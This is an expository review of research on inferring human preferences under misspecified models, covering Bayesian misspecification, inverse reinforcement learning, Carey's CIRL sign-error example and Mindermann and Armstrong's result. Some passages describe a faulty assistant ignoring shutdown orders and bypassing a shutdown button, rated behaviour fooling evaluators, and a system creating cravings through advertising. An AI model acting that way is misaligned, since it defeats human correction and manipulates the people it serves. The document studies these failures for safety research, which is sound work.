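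The argument applies most directly to approval prediction, where the goal is to look good to the overseer. Christiano's U doesn't reward a design that briefly fools people if they would see through it after long reflection. Kumar and Garrabrant define actual preferences as what people want upon reflection, and U is an attempt to describe those preferences. But the AI acts on its estimate of U. If that estimate is wrong, people have only their ordinary judgement to detect the error, and the AI can predict that judgement much better than it can predict U.

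Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of a goal, the AI would minimise what it should maximise, which would be far worse in a system whose goal encodes what people care about than in one that solves puzzles. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system manipulate people or hide what it was doing. Very detailed models of people might be conscious and able to suffer, a possibility that Bostrom calls mind crime.

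They leave room for human models because, without one, it is hard to tell a system what to do in a complicated situation. Even a transport problem contains information about the people who will travel. They advise deciding early whether a system will model people, then either doing it very well or not at all. Avoiding human models would mean training on something like computer-generated virtual worlds instead of human text. Developers of the leading language models have trained theirs on human text, so these systems contain a great deal of information about people, whether or not anyone uses it to define a goal.

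People can still build one line of a transit system and time the journeys, which checks the design independently of how it looks, but they have no equivalent check for U.

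## What happens when the class contains no good model of the person?

A class narrow enough to search may contain no good model of the person. Bayes' rule still requires the weights to add up to 1, so even when every model in the class has predicted badly, the weight that the worst models lose goes to the others. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions and with independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the models with the lowest expected log loss. These models are the closest to the truth in the class, but they may still be far from it.

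### Certain of the wrong rule

Suppose Ada keeps her rule but also rejects every request from a new supplier. One of the ten features records whether the supplier is new, and one request in twenty comes from a new supplier. Her answers now depend on four features, but the class still contains only rules that use at most three. As before, each model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the answer its rule predicts.

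Her old rule is now wrong about 1.9 per cent of requests, the ones from new suppliers that she would once have approved. Any rule in the class that uses the supplier must ignore at least one of her other three features, and the best of these rules are wrong about 11.9 per cent of requests. The old rule is therefore the closest model in the class, and the posterior concentrates on it. After 200 answers, the odds favouring it over the next-closest rule usually exceed a trillion to one. The learner then assigns nearly all its probability to a false rule, and further answers increase that probability.

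The remaining errors all involve requests from new suppliers that fit the old rule. The learner gives these requests a 95 per cent chance of approval, but Ada always rejects them. Letting the learner estimate how often Ada has off days makes this slightly worse, because it would attribute the rejections to off days, settle on a rate of 1.9 per cent, and raise the predicted chance of approval to 98 per cent. An office might accept an assistant that gets one request in 53 wrong, but probably not if most fraud comes from new suppliers.

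The posterior may also never settle. If half of all requests come from new suppliers, three rules tie for closest. All three approve only reversible requests from established suppliers. One adds no other condition, one adds only that the request must be cheap, and one adds only that it must be urgent. Each is wrong about one request in sixteen. Most of the time, the learner will be nearly certain of one of the three, and it will occasionally switch to another. A majority vote of the three rules would be right about every request, because no two are wrong about the same one. Bayesian updating doesn't find this combination because it moves weight towards single models, however well they would do together. This example supports the participant in the 2016 discussion who wanted a guarantee for knowledge spread over many predictors.

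### Good predictions, wrong preferences

The learner's mistakes about new suppliers become visible to anyone who watches Ada's office for long enough, but Steinhardt and Evans were more concerned about mistakes that nobody can see. In reward inference, the learner adjusts the preferences it attributes to a person until its predicted actions match the real ones. If another part of the model is slightly wrong, the learner can compensate by inferring false preferences, and its predictions may still be good.

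One such mistake is to misjudge which actions are open to the person. Suppose Ada has no authority to approve requests above a certain sum, but the learner assumes she does. It sees her turn down every large request and may infer that she strongly dislikes large projects. When the learner works from video, it also has to determine what counts as an action. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand. An off-the-shelf program for recognising actions has a built-in answer to what counts as an action, and the learner can't correct that answer from the video.

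A learner can also misjudge what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this would infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys resetting passwords.

Steinhardt and Evans worked through a case of procrastination in more detail. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The effort lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much finishing is worth to her. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. One learner assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. A second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight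 to the near term, which can make people put off work day after day.

After Alice had delayed for six days, the first learner put a very high probability on the idea that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now treated all her behaviour as noise. The second learner never put a high probability on the idea that she didn't care. This was a simulation of an invented person, so it doesn't measure how often real learners would go wrong, but people often put off a task and then finish it.

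Long-term plans cause a further problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 per cent of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small errors elsewhere in the model can outweigh that advantage. If the first model gives the boring task a 99 per cent chance every day, including the last, its total log loss is 5.6. Suppose the second model gives the right action a 99 per cent chance on the last day but only 93 per cent on each of the others, because it slightly overestimates how often people take a day off. Its loss is 7.2. If the two models started with equal weight, the odds are then about five to one in favour of the wrong one, and after ten such people they are over eight million to one.

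The error would show up if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model would predict that the person carries on with the boring task. So this kind of misspecification can harm an imitator too, once circumstances change.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real life offers more clues. Someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone reading for pleasure, so a model that correctly identifies the goal should also predict the details better. They find this reasonable but point to a case in which a similar expectation failed. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but for years language models that treated text as a simple chain predicted the next word better than models with trees built in. (Today's large language models have no trees built in either.) The available records may also leave out the days that would reveal the person's goal. For example, a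 website's logs could show a student reading course notes all term without showing the exam or the job that followed.

They suggest that learners could focus on the few predictions most closely tied to what the person wants, such as those about day 100. That might help with plans, but not with Bob, a smoker in another of their examples, who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior well in every situation, so better predictions won't refute it.

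### How wrong can the error model be?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually relies on one of three error models. The simplest assumes that people always act optimally. The Boltzmann model assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions, and that they make mistakes most often when the options are close in value. The third, maximum causal entropy, is similar but assumes that people aim for a mix of high reward and varied behaviour. All three are plainly too simple for real people, so their usefulness depends on how much error they can tolerate.

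*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines precisely when an error model tolerates a given departure from it. The model does so if a learner that assumes it always infers a reward equivalent to the true one, even though the person departs from the model in that way. Two rewards are equivalent by the paper's weaker standard if they make the same policies (ways of acting) optimal, and by its stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

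Unlike the assumption of optimal behaviour, which tolerates no departures, the Boltzmann model tolerates many. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model treats the most frequent action in each situation as the best one, so it can work out the best policy for anyone who chooses the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. But none of the three models tolerates a wrong assumption about how the world responds to actions, or about how much less people value later rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions that describe every departure the three models tolerate, and extends some of the results to wider classes of error model.

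A standard that allows no inequivalence can't distinguish small mistakes from large ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the size of the reward error depends on the size of the human model's error. They measured the model's error by the extra log loss from using it in place of the true model, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

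Their first theorem is a discouraging result about actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions and any assumed human model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the ones observed, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. Those actions are a tiny part of everything the person might do, so the change barely affects the model's overall accuracy. But a learner that knew about the change would infer a very different reward from the same data.

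Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have biases aimed at the very actions someone happened to record. Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a smooth, single-peaked function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least *c*. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average extra log loss of the human model

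so halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition roughly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. This sounds natural, but the paper includes a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

The theorem is better at showing that errors shrink together than at showing how large they are. For shortsighted people, for example, the paper bounds the extra log loss in terms of the discount factor, which is the weight someone gives to a reward one step later. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.90 and an assumed factor of 0.95, the bound is 100, whereas guessing evenly among the five actions would give an extra log loss of at most 1.6.

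The experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, the researchers simulated demonstrators who were shortsighted, overconfident about their control or still learning. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. As they gradually moved the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, in each experiment the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than inferring a person's values.

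Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the much more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and never establish whether the condition in their second theorem usually holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure of how far apart two rewards are, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

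How large an error is can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a customer prefers coffee to tea so slightly that he would choose it 50.5 per cent of the time under the Boltzmann model. The café keeps its tea nearer the till, which changes one choice in a hundred, so he chooses coffee 49.5 per cent of the time. A learner that doesn't account for the tea's position infers that he prefers tea. In squared distance this error is tiny, because both the true and inferred preferences are close to zero. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of a reward, so reversing the preference gives the largest possible error.

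Which measure is right depends on why the choices are so nearly even. If the customer hardly cares what he drinks, the mistake does him almost no harm. But patients might choose almost at random between two treatments because they can't understand the leaflet, and then inferring the reverse of their real preference could do serious harm. Reward inference should therefore be most dangerous where people find it hard to act on what they care about.

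An imperfect account of people's biases seems much better than none. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that assuming the Boltzmann model for people with other biases greatly harmed inference, in randomly generated problems and in a driving simulation. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did far better. Even a learner that assumed the wrong kind of shortsightedness did better than one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour.

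### An assistance game with a sign error

In an assistance game, a system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is, and learns about it from the person's actions and orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such a system has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this reason can disappear if the class of rewards the system considers doesn't include the true one.

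In Carey's example, the system chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on which of two equally likely preferences the person has. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error.

| | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Its value to a system with the sign error | 2 | 54 |
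| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |

A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Even if it learns the person's preference perfectly, the values it considers do not include −50. There is a 5 per cent chance that the system is faulty and the person has the second preference, which reduces the average result by 2.5, more than all the other cases can make up.

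Giving the person a shutdown button doesn't help on its own. Shutting down is worth 0, so the faulty system ignores the order. If the programmers force the system to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But a faulty system will bypass the button if it can. The programmers could make shutting down worth as much to the system as carrying on, but this fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit.

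Carey also considers a safeguard from Milli and colleagues, in which the system predicts the person's orders during a trial period and afterwards defers to the person if the predictions were poor. Suppose the person always picks the better of two actions, but the system's model treats them as one action and the system always performs the worse one. Its predictions are perfect, so it passes the trial and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify even if the rest of the system is full of errors.

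These examples show what can happen, but not how often it happens. Carey chose the payoffs so that one error would be disastrous. Still, a designer who uses a system's uncertainty about the reward to keep it obedient is relying on the class to contain the truth.

### Noticing that nothing fits

The obvious remedy is a wider class, which for Ada requires few extra examples. There are at most 13.8 million rules on up to four features, so specifying one takes 24 bits instead of 15. The number of random examples that guarantees 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence rises from 267 to 389. Allowing a fifth feature raises it to 614, and from there each extra feature nearly doubles the number of bits. Widening the class in this way does not help if the request form has no box for the supplier.

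A learner could also try to detect that its class is too narrow. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that tracking uncertainty isn't enough, because the robot is only uncertain about which of its hypotheses is right. Their robot arm also estimated how well any of its hypotheses explained what a person had just done, and used that estimate to decide how to learn from the person's action. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop and the robot has no hypothesis about laptops, it should learn little from the push instead of concluding that the person likes a longer route.

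This would catch some of the mistakes described above, but a check on overall fit would miss the one about Ada. The learner's models give her a 5 per cent chance of breaking her rule, and she breaks the old rule only 1.9 per cent of the time, so the old rule seems to fit better than expected. To find the mistake, someone would have to look at which requests led her to break the old rule. In 1,000 answers there would be about 19 such requests, all from new suppliers, which is practically impossible by chance. The person who works for 99 boring days would also pass a check on overall fit, and Carey's merged actions would pass any check on predictions.

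### Covering an evaluator's beliefs

Much of current AI training relies on people's ratings of what the systems do. People rate what they believe happened, which may not be what did. In an early experiment, people gave a simulated robot hand good ratings for holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgment of the event the evaluator believed had happened. A learner that knew the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball could infer that grasping is good.

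Their model has a list of features the evaluator cares about, the true strength of each feature in every possible course of events, the strength the evaluator believes it has after each observation, and the set of values the evaluator might place on the features. Two sums connect these:

rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

true worth = sum over features of (actual strength × value)

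If the learner knows the model, it can solve the first equation for the values and put them into the second. In one of the paper's examples, a child rates four stories, and children care about exactly four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The learner solves the four equations given by the ratings and finds that the child values these features at −2, 2, 1 and −1.

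Sometimes several sets of values fit the ratings but disagree about true worth. Lang and Forré call the range of these disagreements the ambiguity of the model. If an evaluator overlooks the security flaw in a piece of code, and no other code they rate has a flaw they notice, a set of values that rewards flaws fits their ratings as well as one that punishes them. Adding one piece of code whose flaw they notice removes the ambiguity, even though they still overlook the flaw in the first.

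All this assumes that the learner knows exactly how the evaluator thinks, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré therefore replace the exact model with a broader one that *covers* it. One model covers another if, for every set of values the second allows, the first allows a set that produces the same ratings for all observations and the same true worth for all courses of events. The two models can have quite different features.

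A covering model can provably always represent the evaluator's ratings and the true worth. If it also has no ambiguity, any values in it that reproduce the ratings give the correct true worth, and nobody has to find out which features the evaluator uses. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, and often more. Suppose the designer of the story-writer splits scariness into frightening pictures and frightening plots. The new model covers the old one because it can assign both features the value 1. But if only one of the four stories is frightening, and its pictures and plot contribute equally, the ratings also fit values of 5 for pictures and −3 for plots. The learner now needs a fifth story, or a reason to think that children value the two features equally.

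In the paper's main example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell how high the hand and button are. The true evaluator doesn't care about the orientation of the scene. A covering model that tracks every position, but allows only rewards that stay the same when someone rotates or reflects the grid, has no ambiguity. If the model also allows other rewards, it still covers the evaluator, but the ratings can't rule out a reward that favours pressing in one position and penalises it equally in the mirror image. Those two positions look the same from below, so the effects cancel out in every rating.

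A wider class therefore protects against misspecification only if the observations or a further assumption can resolve the ambiguity it leaves. For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a large AI model. Its internal representations would supply the features, provided that a linear map can turn them into the evaluator's concepts. A second version of the AI model would supply the evaluator's beliefs, so it would have to miss whatever the evaluator misses. For this version, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable model. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model can imitate a person's answers while its internal representations still track the truth. The proposal also requires the evaluator to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes.

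Lang and Forré's work is purely theoretical, and its guarantee requires exact covering. They leave an approximate version for later research. Without one, a designer whose model only nearly covers the evaluator faces the problem in Hong and colleagues' first theorem, where a nearly correct human model led to a badly wrong reward.

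## Does a model that predicts a person show what the person wants?

Lang and Forré's method works only if the learner knows how an evaluator's beliefs are wrong. More observations of the evaluator can't replace that knowledge, because even a perfect model of a person's behaviour doesn't show what the person wants.

Christiano isolates this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, on Arbital, by assuming that the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and thought that people had made very little headway on it. Inferring what a person wants would be hard even if the person made only simple decisions in a toy world.

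With such a table, a system could imitate the person perfectly in every situation, including new ones. But greater accuracy leads only to imitation. To act better than the person, the system has to know which entries in the table are mistakes, so everything it does differently from the person depends on its model of the person's errors. In a narrow task, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work. Christiano doubted that this holds for designing a city or running a company.

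He also thought that an error model was unlikely to be easier to write than a complete model of behaviour. For example, to predict which move a chess player will overlook, you have to know how the player looks for moves. An error model that covered everything people overlook might have to be as complicated as the brain.

Observing a person isn't enough to pick the right error model from a class, even though this method works for models of behaviour. Observations only show which models predict best, and very different combinations of preferences and mistakes can make identical predictions.

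### Ada on a Friday afternoon

Suppose Ada always approves requests in the morning and rejects identical ones late on Friday. An account of her behavior needs a reward, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. If rejecting a request is always worth 0, at least five accounts fit her behavior.

| Planner | Value of approving in the morning | Value of approving on Friday | What would serve her best |
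|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action in the morning, but is tired on Friday and rejects everything | 1 | 1 | Approve both |
| Always picks the better action | 1 | −1 | Approve only the morning request |
| Always picks the worse action | −1 | 1 | Approve only the Friday request |
| Picks the worse action in the morning, but is tired on Friday and rejects everything | −1 | −1 | Reject both |
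| Acts this way whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |

All five predict the same behaviour, but their recommendations cover every possible way of handling the two requests. Most people would take only the first two seriously. Ada may be tired, or she may have a good reason to avoid Friday approvals, such as having nobody to deal with problems over the weekend.

Watching her in more situations is of limited help. If she approves Friday requests after a cup of coffee, that seems to support the first account, but it also fits the view that she is always rational and values Friday approvals only when she has had coffee.

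In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong prove the general result that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the behaviour. Like Christiano, they assume that the system already knows everything the person would do, so further observation can't help.

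A system's regret is how far its result falls short of the best it could have achieved. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the system does, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

### Why short descriptions don't help

A learner with too many possibilities usually favours the ones with short descriptions. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this isn't enough to find a person's preferences. Their argument starts from any pair of planner and reward that produces the person's behaviour, including the true pair.

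1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour. A description of the pair, plus one short instruction, is therefore also a description of the behaviour.
2. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into an account of a perfectly rational person. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
3. Similar instructions build an account of a perfectly anti-rational person, who picks the action with the lowest reward, and an account of someone who wants nothing and acts from habit.
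4. These three accounts are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest account that fits.

Reversing both parts of the true account also takes only a few instructions. The reversed account predicts exactly the same behaviour but attributes the opposite preferences to the person.

Suppose the shortest description of Ada's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, the account in which she is perfectly rational takes 1,000,100, and the true account, which separates her preferences from her mistakes, takes 1,001,000. A prior proportional to 2^−*L*, where *L* is an account's length in bits, then gives the rational account 2^900 times as much weight as the true one. Her answers will never change that ratio, because both accounts give the same probability to everything she does.

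The 1,000 extra bits are an assumption. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for something similar but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person has to include the strength of each bias like this. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument. We would expect more agreement if behaviour alone settled these questions.

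The result also depends on the language used to measure the length of descriptions. Someone could invent a language in which the true account is a single character and every other account is enormously long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude this by considering only languages in which operations such as reversing a reward take short programs. Even then, they show only that the true account and its reverse have comparable lengths. A difference of twenty bits would make the shorter one about a million times more likely, so simplicity could strongly favour the true account, but nothing guarantees that the true account is the shorter one.

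Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. According to an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the problem remains even if long running times also count against an account. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours an account in which the person wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours one in which the person is perfectly rational or anti-rational. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three accounts, but a new account could still combine two of them, using one for half of the situations and the other for the rest.

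### A box labelled "utility function"

Christiano described a similar failure in an online discussion with Jacob Cannell under Kaj Sotala's post *Concept Safety*. Cannell thought that the easy goal inference problem was fairly easy, and that about a hundred lines of mathematics might solve it. He suggested defining the class of all agents that learn and plan to maximise a reward, with a slot for the utility function. With unlimited computation and perfect data, one could then find the best-fitting agent and give its utility function to a more capable planner.

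Christiano agreed that this would produce an excellent model of behaviour, but saw no reason to expect the box labelled "utility function" to contain what the person valued. The simplest good model of a person would probably describe the many processes that shape behaviour. That description could sit inside the box. For instance, the utility function could compute what the person would do and reward exactly that action, which would make the person perfectly rational, as in the theorem.

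Cannell answered that the few bits he imposed through the prior hardly mattered with so much data, and that one should judge the system by its results. Christiano said this was his point, because if the data overwhelm the prior, the structure the programmer imposes has no influence on what ends up in the box.

After writing out the equations for such an agent, Cannell conceded that its world model and its reward could substitute for each other. He proposed limiting the world model to roughly the complexity of the human cortex and training it first on observations without actions, so that it couldn't encode the person's preferences. Christiano replied that the reward could still encode the person's mistakes, and that such a reward would fit the data far better than any model of a perfect planner.

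Cannell also suggested a practical test: recording experts playing Atari games, inferring a reward from their play and training a system on that reward. A system trained to imitate the experts would copy their errors, but one that inferred the score might play better than they did. Christiano agreed that this would probably work, but he expected the advantage to disappear with unlimited data because existing methods would end up doing whatever the experts most often did.

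Suppose an expert always dodges left, even when dodging right is better. One account is that the expert plays for the score and makes random mistakes 5 per cent of the time. Another adds that the expert likes dodging left, which makes the account 200 bits longer. Each bad dodge then adds about 4.3 bits to the total description length under the first account and about 0.07 under the second. The totals are equal after about 47 bad dodges, and each later one multiplies the odds in favour of the second account by about 19. So the learner plays best while it has too little data to describe the expert accurately.

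Cannell's later versions relied on increasingly detailed assumptions about how the brain works. He eventually told Wei Dai his intuition that fully carrying out this approach seemed to require reverse engineering the brain. That would take far more than a hundred lines of mathematics, and it would lose much of the advantage of specifying a class, because the programmers would again need to know how people work.

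### Realistic people and clear values

Charlie Steiner saw a tension between giving a model clear values and making it psychologically realistic. The model with the clearest values is the perfectly rational agent of economics. If we use it to explain why people buy lottery tickets and drive without seat belts, we have to conclude that they value doing these things for their own sake. A more realistic model can allow for laziness, bias and failure to foresee consequences. But each allowance adds another way to explain an action without referring to values, so the same behaviour becomes weaker evidence of what people want.

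Steiner considered whether the methods that stop neural networks from memorising their training data might also help here. Designers often add a penalty to training that favours networks with some desirable property besides accuracy. In principle, a penalty could favour models that describe people as people describe one another, in terms of beliefs and desires. Steiner expected such a penalty to be much more complicated than the usual ones, because human ideas about desire are fuzzy. If designers also had to learn the penalty from data, they would need a way to tell whether they had learned the right one.

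He once thought that the right kind of human model would learn values automatically if trained to predict people. He came to doubt that such a model exists, because any model flexible enough to represent human values can probably also predict people without learning those values. At the extreme, a model could track every atom in a person's body and represent the person as assigning high utility to whatever the atoms do next.

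### Does a mistake imply a preference?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, was more optimistic. She argued that calling something a bias assumes there is a real preference that the bias frustrates. People who notice a bias in themselves usually think they did something stupid, not that they have no idea what they want. If there were no real difference between biases and preferences, she couldn't see how any choice could be right or wrong.

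Kosoy imagined an intelligent alien species with its own values and biases. If thousands of brilliant people studied these aliens for generations, with the aliens' full cooperation, they would probably come to understand what the aliens valued. They could then do the same for a second species and a third. By then the work would resemble discovering physical laws, a process that Solomonoff's theory of prediction describes mathematically. She expected that someone could describe the discovery of values mathematically too.

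Christiano doubted that a person has a single set of preferences to find. A person may consist of several processes that want different things. Preferences may change over time, depend on which options are available, or conflict in ways that the person would resolve differently depending on how they reflected. He asked what Kosoy's method would infer about a committee. She showed that if the members cooperate and reach an efficient compromise, the committee acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. He answered that hardly any real committee has reached such a compromise, so her argument assumed away the difficulty.

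She then suggested that people's mistakes come partly from having too little time to think. Suppose someone takes a homeopathic pill when rushed, but takes a conventional one after working through the evidence from a controlled trial. A method that used both choices could infer that the person wants to get well and was mistaken about homeopathy. This clue is promising, and ordinary behaviour contains many similar cases. But the method has to assume that longer thinking usually corrects mistakes. People can also talk themselves into bad decisions, and a change of mind alone doesn't show whether someone has corrected a mistake or made one.

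Kosoy is probably right that people could learn a lot about the aliens' values. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the researchers would bring their own ideas of what a mistake looks like. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they don't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. A programmer who could write them down could give them to an AI, but nobody knows how long the written version would be.

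### Values without a test

Taylor, who took part in the same discussion, worried less about whether values exist than about how anyone would notice if a method extracted the wrong ones. People can check short-term predictions of behaviour, but a person's behaviour might never contradict the wrong values. Taylor therefore thought researchers would more or less have to get cognitive science right on the first attempt.

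She suggested that a more cautious solution might use a class of error models instead of committing to one. The system would choose actions that achieve something worthwhile even if the least favourable model in the class is true. Suppose the class for Ada's Friday request contains only the first two accounts in the table. Approving the request at once is worth 1 if Ada is tired and −1 if she has a good reason to refuse. Holding it until the next morning might be worth 0.8 either way, since she values morning approvals under both accounts. A system following the worst-case rule holds the request, and Ada gains without anyone finding out why she rejects things on Fridays.

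But if the class contains all five accounts, waiting is worth −0.8 under the third and fourth, and approving any request is worth −1 under at least one account. Rejection is the only action that does no harm under any account, so the system rejects everything, including the morning requests that Ada approves. The rule helps only if someone has already removed the perverse accounts, and observations can't be used to rule them out. Taylor offered the suggestion as a possibility and didn't work out which class would be suitable.

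Averaging over the accounts has a different weakness. It can reward a system for manipulating people, as the appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* illustrate. Suppose a system can use advertising to make someone crave a product that is very easy to supply. Under one account, the craving is a real preference, and under another, the advertisement has overridden the person's judgement. Both fit everything the person does. If satisfying the craving is worth 1,000 under the first account and −5 under the second, a system that gives the first only a 1 per cent chance still expects to gain about 5 by advertising. Averaging therefore gives the system a reason to create preferences that it can easily satisfy, whereas the worst-case rule would leave the person alone.

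### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system could learn someone's biases with a few added assumptions. Their simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were shortsighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged how often their moves would go wrong. Another was optimal, and each also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all.

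A neural network acted as the planner, taking a map and a set of rewards and returning actions. To infer a reward, the researchers adjusted it until the network's actions matched the demonstrator's. In every method, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. In one, they also assumed that the true rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps, and trained the network on those. In another, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to copy simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

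The researchers measured how much of the possible reward a system would obtain if it planned perfectly with the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator after the walls had moved.

| Method | Reward obtained, average over all demonstrators | Reward obtained, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
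| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Start near optimal, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method predicted actions best but recovered almost nothing about the rewards, so here the better human model reveals less about what the demonstrator wants. The result was similar for the shortsighted demonstrator, whose actions it predicted 62.8 per cent of the time, against 56.1 per cent for the method that started near optimal. Training presumably filled the reward slots with whatever helped prediction, as Christiano had warned could happen with the labelled box.

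Adding either assumption made the inferred rewards useful, and both methods beat the fixed error models on average. But Shah and colleagues were cautious, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. When they replaced the network with an exact planner for the optimal demonstrator, the system obtained 98.1 per cent of the possible reward. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases.

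Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion does. The exact planner did well with demonstrators who always took the action they thought best, even when they were biased, but obtained only 8.7 per cent with some noisy demonstrators. Its average was 71.9 per cent, well below both learning methods. Since real people are noisy, an exact planner with the wrong error model doesn't look like a safe choice either.

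Real people would pose other problems. Shah and colleagues note that a person may have different biases in different tasks, which would weaken the assumption that all the methods shared. Knowing the true rewards for thousands of tasks is also realistic only where people agree on the aim, as in a game. Training a learner on such tasks would help it interpret choices about careers or medical treatment only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in those choices.

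Once a learner knows a person's bias, the bias can help it infer what the person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person stands near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell where that reward is.

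### Where could the assumptions come from?

Looking inside the person might supply some of the missing information. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* give another example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same call, but the procedures differ, since one uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read Alice's procedure might be able to tell which reward she wants. With a real brain, they would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, which requires further assumptions.

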